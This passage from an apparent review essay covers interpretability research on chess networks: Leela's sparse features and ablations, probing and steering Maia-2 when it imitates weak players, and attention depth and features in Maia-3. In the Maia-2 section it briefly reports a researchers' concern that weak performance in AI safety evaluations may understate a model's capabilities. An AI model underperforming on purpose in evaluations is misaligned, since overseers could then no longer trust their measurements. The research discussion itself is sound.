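They trained two kinds of replacement layer, each of which uses sparse features to imitate one step of the network's computation. A transcoder imitates the feed-forward step. It resembles the autoencoder above but predicts the step's output from the step's input. The other kind, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), imitates the attention step. Each Lorsa feature carries a single number between squares, so one can see which square the number came from. Each of the 15 layers has 16,384 features of each kind, which makes almost half a million in total. In each layer, 30 features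 of each kind are active per square.

Every replacement layer accounts for more than 60% of the variation in the step it imitates, but the weakest layers, mostly those for attention in the middle of the network, miss a good deal of it. Any knowledge in the part they miss would not appear among the features.

Three chess players, the strongest rated above 2100 and the weakest above 1000, scored features and ordinary neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistently each one responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. To keep the comparison blind, the players couldn't see where a Lorsa feature's information came from, which probably lowered its score. The features were also fairly simple, with average complexity scores of 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for Lorsa features.

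Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for some of the features they could interpret, and measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

| Feature | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
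| Queen exchange | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square the chosen move starts from | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square the chosen move lands on | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| High value | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value | 14 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Of the features in the table, the high-value feature is the closest to an evaluation. Its rule covers every square of any position to which the network assigns a value above 0.8. When the feature is active, the position's value is nearly always above that threshold, but the feature is inactive on more than half the squares in such positions.

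Low recall usually means that the human description is broader than the feature. Lin and colleagues attribute it mainly to feature splitting, where several narrower features each cover part of what a person would call one concept. One feature might respond to positions won by extra material and another to mating attacks. The starting-square feature covers only 1.7% of starting squares, so it would take about 60 features of that size to cover them all. Recall is also counted by square, so the high-value feature could have low recall even if it is active on some squares of every winning position. Either way, if the feature is inactive on a square, that is no evidence that the network evaluates the position as not winning.

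A last-layer feature that follows the network's value could also restate the verdict without containing any reason for it.

### A missed mate in one

To see what features do, Lin and colleagues changed their strength and let the rest of the network run as usual. If $a$ is a feature's activation and $w$ its direction, the new activations are

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, w$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution. In the main example, White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. A bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. The network nevertheless slightly prefers to take that knight with a pawn. The table shows its probabilities for three moves in the original position, with White's g2 pawn removed, and with the pawn in place but the feature that detects it removed.

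| Move | Original | No pawn on g2 | No pawn feature on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The network does represent the facts behind the mate. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this route in all three reduced the mate's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Setting $\alpha = -2$ reduced it to 0.7%, but this reverses the features instead of removing them, so the smaller drop is a better measure of their normal contribution. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends. It is active on g7 but not on h7, and copying it to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, reduced the mate's probability to 9.3%.

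The g2 pawn's great importance is harder to explain. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to this protection and becomes less sensitive to immediate wins. When they removed the pawn feature, the queen-exchange feature on h3 weakened by 37%. They infer that the network then treats the queen as unprotected and therefore favours moving it.

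This explains only a small part of the effect. Directly steering against the exchange feature raised the mate's probability by 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn feature raised it by 62. The steering also raised the probability of taking on d7 by two points, while removing the pawn feature reduced that move's probability to almost zero.

Missing the mate may also not matter much. If the other two captures win as well, playing one of them still wins the game, like the Hex network's wasted moves in won positions. Without the g2 pawn, the other captures might be much riskier, which would leave the mate as the clear choice. One could test this by checking with an engine whether the alternatives still win in each version of the position.

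Lin and colleagues also looked at the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues used as their main example. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, where the rook later gives mate, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer moved this information to g6. This is consistent with the earlier evidence of look-ahead and adds detail about what information moves between the squares.

More generally, the network's top two moves in a position depend on largely different features. On average, the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 most influential features, and only about three when the network rated one move much higher. This is partly because the policy head scores each move using only its start and end squares.

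### Playing like a weaker player

Leela learns to play well, whereas the Maia networks learn to predict what a human of a given rating would play, including mistakes. A researcher can give Maia the same position with different ratings and compare its internal activations without changing its weights.

In *Playing Dumb*, posted in November, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this to ask whether Maia-2 has less chess knowledge available when it imitates weak players, or has the same knowledge but uses it differently. They collected 1.15 million positions where the network blunders at the lowest rating setting, switches to the best move at some higher setting, and keeps choosing it at every setting above that. A blunder here is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

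They first trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as forks, pins, and whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others, and those trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

This rules out a large loss of the measured concepts, but Maia-2's design makes that result less surprising. The model first processes the board without the rating. The rating enters only in the next two transformer blocks, which adjust the activations they receive, so facts that depend only on the current board could easily survive. The concepts also don't cover planning several moves ahead, as Jiao and colleagues acknowledge.

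They therefore tried to get better moves from the same activations. In one test they retrained only the final output layer to choose the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the other they left the network's weights unchanged and amplified features from a sparse dictionary.

Their dictionary had 16,384 features for the output of each block's feed-forward step. To match features with a concept, they ran the network on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept and scored each feature by its AUC, the probability that the feature is more active in a random position with the concept than in a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they started with named concepts and looked for features that fitted them.

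During play, they took up to 20 of the best-matching features in the second block and multiplied their activations by between 2 and 20. They used training positions to choose the number of features and the multiplier. As a control, they did the same with random features. The last two rows of the table cover only the rating settings at which the unchanged network did not yet find the best move.

| | Unchanged | Random features | Matched features | New output layer |
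|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, rating below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move found, rating 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Moves that don't address the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating setting still raised the lowest group's score to 80.0%. Steering the network by amplifying the features changed the probes' accuracy in detecting the concepts by less than one point.

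The steering result is good evidence that useful information remains available at low ratings, because multiplying a feature's activation can only strengthen it if the feature is already active. The result also shows that some of the matched features can affect the move, which a high AUC alone would not show.

However, Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where the best move addresses the concept being tested, which gives the network a substantial hint in both tests. If the concept is an underdefended enemy piece on e5, the best move deals with that piece, often by capturing it. An output layer trained on such positions can learn to favour captures on e5 without learning when they are good. Steering could work similarly. On positions chosen for other concepts, the trained output layers did worse on average than the original, except at the lowest ratings. The researchers take this as evidence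 that each layer uses knowledge of its own concept, but it would also happen if each layer had only learned to favour certain moves, such as captures on a particular square.

A weak player often does much better on a puzzle after being told that there is a piece to win on e5. The player could already see the piece but hadn't picked it out as important. The tests show that Maia-2 at a low rating has the information to benefit from such a hint, but not that it had already identified the best move.

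These findings also don't show that weak human players have hidden expert knowledge. Maia-2 has to imitate both weak and strong players with one set of weights, so training can lead it to compute facts that a real beginner would miss. Jiao and colleagues raise a related concern that a model's poor performance in AI safety evaluations may understate what it can do. They stress that their result doesn't show that language models work the same way or that weak answers are deliberate concealment.

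### Deeper computation at higher ratings

Maia-3, a newer network, makes it possible to look more closely at what the rating changes. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, David Litman (2026) studied a version with eight layers of 16 attention heads. Litman removed each head in turn at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much this changed the network's score for a move. The average depth of the computation is then

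$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes caused by removing the heads in layer $\ell$. If two equally important heads are in layers 2 and 5, the average is 3.5. If the second becomes three times as important, it rises to 4.25, even though the first contributes as much as before.

Litman applied this to forks that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth rose by 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks, and it rose at each of the 18 rating steps. As the rating rose, one head in layer 2 kept contributing about the same amount, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

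Other moves also shifted deeper, including blunders, which the network became less likely to play as the rating rose, so the shift doesn't simply reflect growing confidence in a move. The shift was much larger for forks, which bears on whether a fork is a unit of its own. Litman edited the boards so that a knight move attacked only the king or only the queen. The depth then rose by 0.40 layers for the king and 0.34 for the queen, compared with 0.86 for the complete fork in the same test. It rose by 0.56 when the knight attacked two less valuable pieces. Attacking two targets seems to involve something beyond the two separate attacks, though Litman notes that settling this would require a feature analysis.

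Litman compares the shift with the finding that human players plan further ahead as they improve. The comparison is loose, because deeper layers don't correspond to later moves. If the extra depth were used for look-ahead, the shift should be larger for longer mates, but it was similar for mates in one, two and three moves. The study does show that a change in rating alters which parts of the network contribute to a move. This fits Jiao and colleagues' view that the use of knowledge changes, although they studied a different network.

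### Interpreting Maia-3's features

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer* and broke part of an earlier version of the network into features. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers. Features from the fourth layer also helped to rebuild the output of the fifth.

The researchers described the first features in each layer, which gives a fair sample because the features are in arbitrary order. They labeled six of the 38 features "not interpretable" and one "not fully interpretable". The other descriptions include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a square from which a knight can give check, and a king in danger of mate on the back rank. This sample is better evidence of how many features people can understand than a list of successes would be, but the researchers chose these two layers partly because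 they seemed the most interpretable. Two of the descriptions combine things that seem unrelated, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Either those features are mixtures, or the two cases have something in common that nobody has found.

### Features compared with chunks

Chunks and features are both attempts to divide a player's knowledge into units, and the units depend partly on the researcher's method. Psychologists infer a chunk from pauses, or from pieces that a player repeatedly recalls together. Dictionary learning picks out a feature because it helps rebuild the network's activations from only a few features at a time. A researcher can then remove the feature and see whether the network's move changes, as Lin and colleagues did. Nobody can remove a single chunk from a master's memory, so evidence that chunks affect the choice of move is more indirect.

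A chunk is a group of pieces, while many features describe one square and its relation to other pieces. A master might see a castled king with three pawns as a single chunk, but the same pieces might activate dozens of features on several squares in Leela.

The evidence from mirrored boards suggests that human chunks include the pieces' locations. Gobet and Simon give a practical reason for this. A knight on c3 behind pawns on c4 and d4 controls eight squares, but if the whole group moves two files to the left, the knight controls only four. But they allow that players may also store some patterns without a fixed location.

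Some features detect a pattern anywhere on the board, while others are tied to particular squares. Leela's transcoders apply the same weights to every square, so one feature can detect an enemy knight anywhere, and its location is given by the square where the feature is active. This resembles Holding's proposal that one chunk could serve all over the board. Other features are specific to certain places, such as one in Maia-3 for weakened squares on b3, b6, f3 or f6. Maia-2 doesn't keep separate activations for each square, and its dictionary works on an average over the whole board, so a feature for a threatened piece on e5 has to include the location itself. Maia-3's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the same feature can serve White and Black.

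Counts of chunks and counts of features are both unreliable. Estimates of chunks per position changed when researchers replaced the physical board with a screen and stopped counting single pieces as chunks. For features, the researcher sets the size of the dictionary and often how many features are active at once. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight types of dictionary on the same layer of a network trained on Othello. Each had 8,192 features, but with their usual settings, the average number active at once ranged from about 33 to 1,808.

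The features can also change from one run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with different random starting weights on the same language model. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were the same across runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, and that small dictionaries miss some features entirely. They concluded that these dictionaries don't provide a unique and complete list of basic units.

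Human players can also divide a position at several levels. Gobet and Clarkson describe a 1992 experiment in which players sorted the pieces into groups, combined these into larger groups, and split them into smaller ones. Masters made larger groups at every level. If knowledge is organised this way, there may be no single correct size for a chunk or a feature.

This doesn't make the units arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear when they trained another dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the network's output. The unstable ones mattered little individually, but together they reflected structure that was present in every run, though each dictionary divided it differently. Similarly, one dictionary might split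 Leela's representation of a winning position into three features and another into five. Training several dictionaries on Leela's last layer would show whether the high-value feature reappears, or only the group of activations it belongs to.
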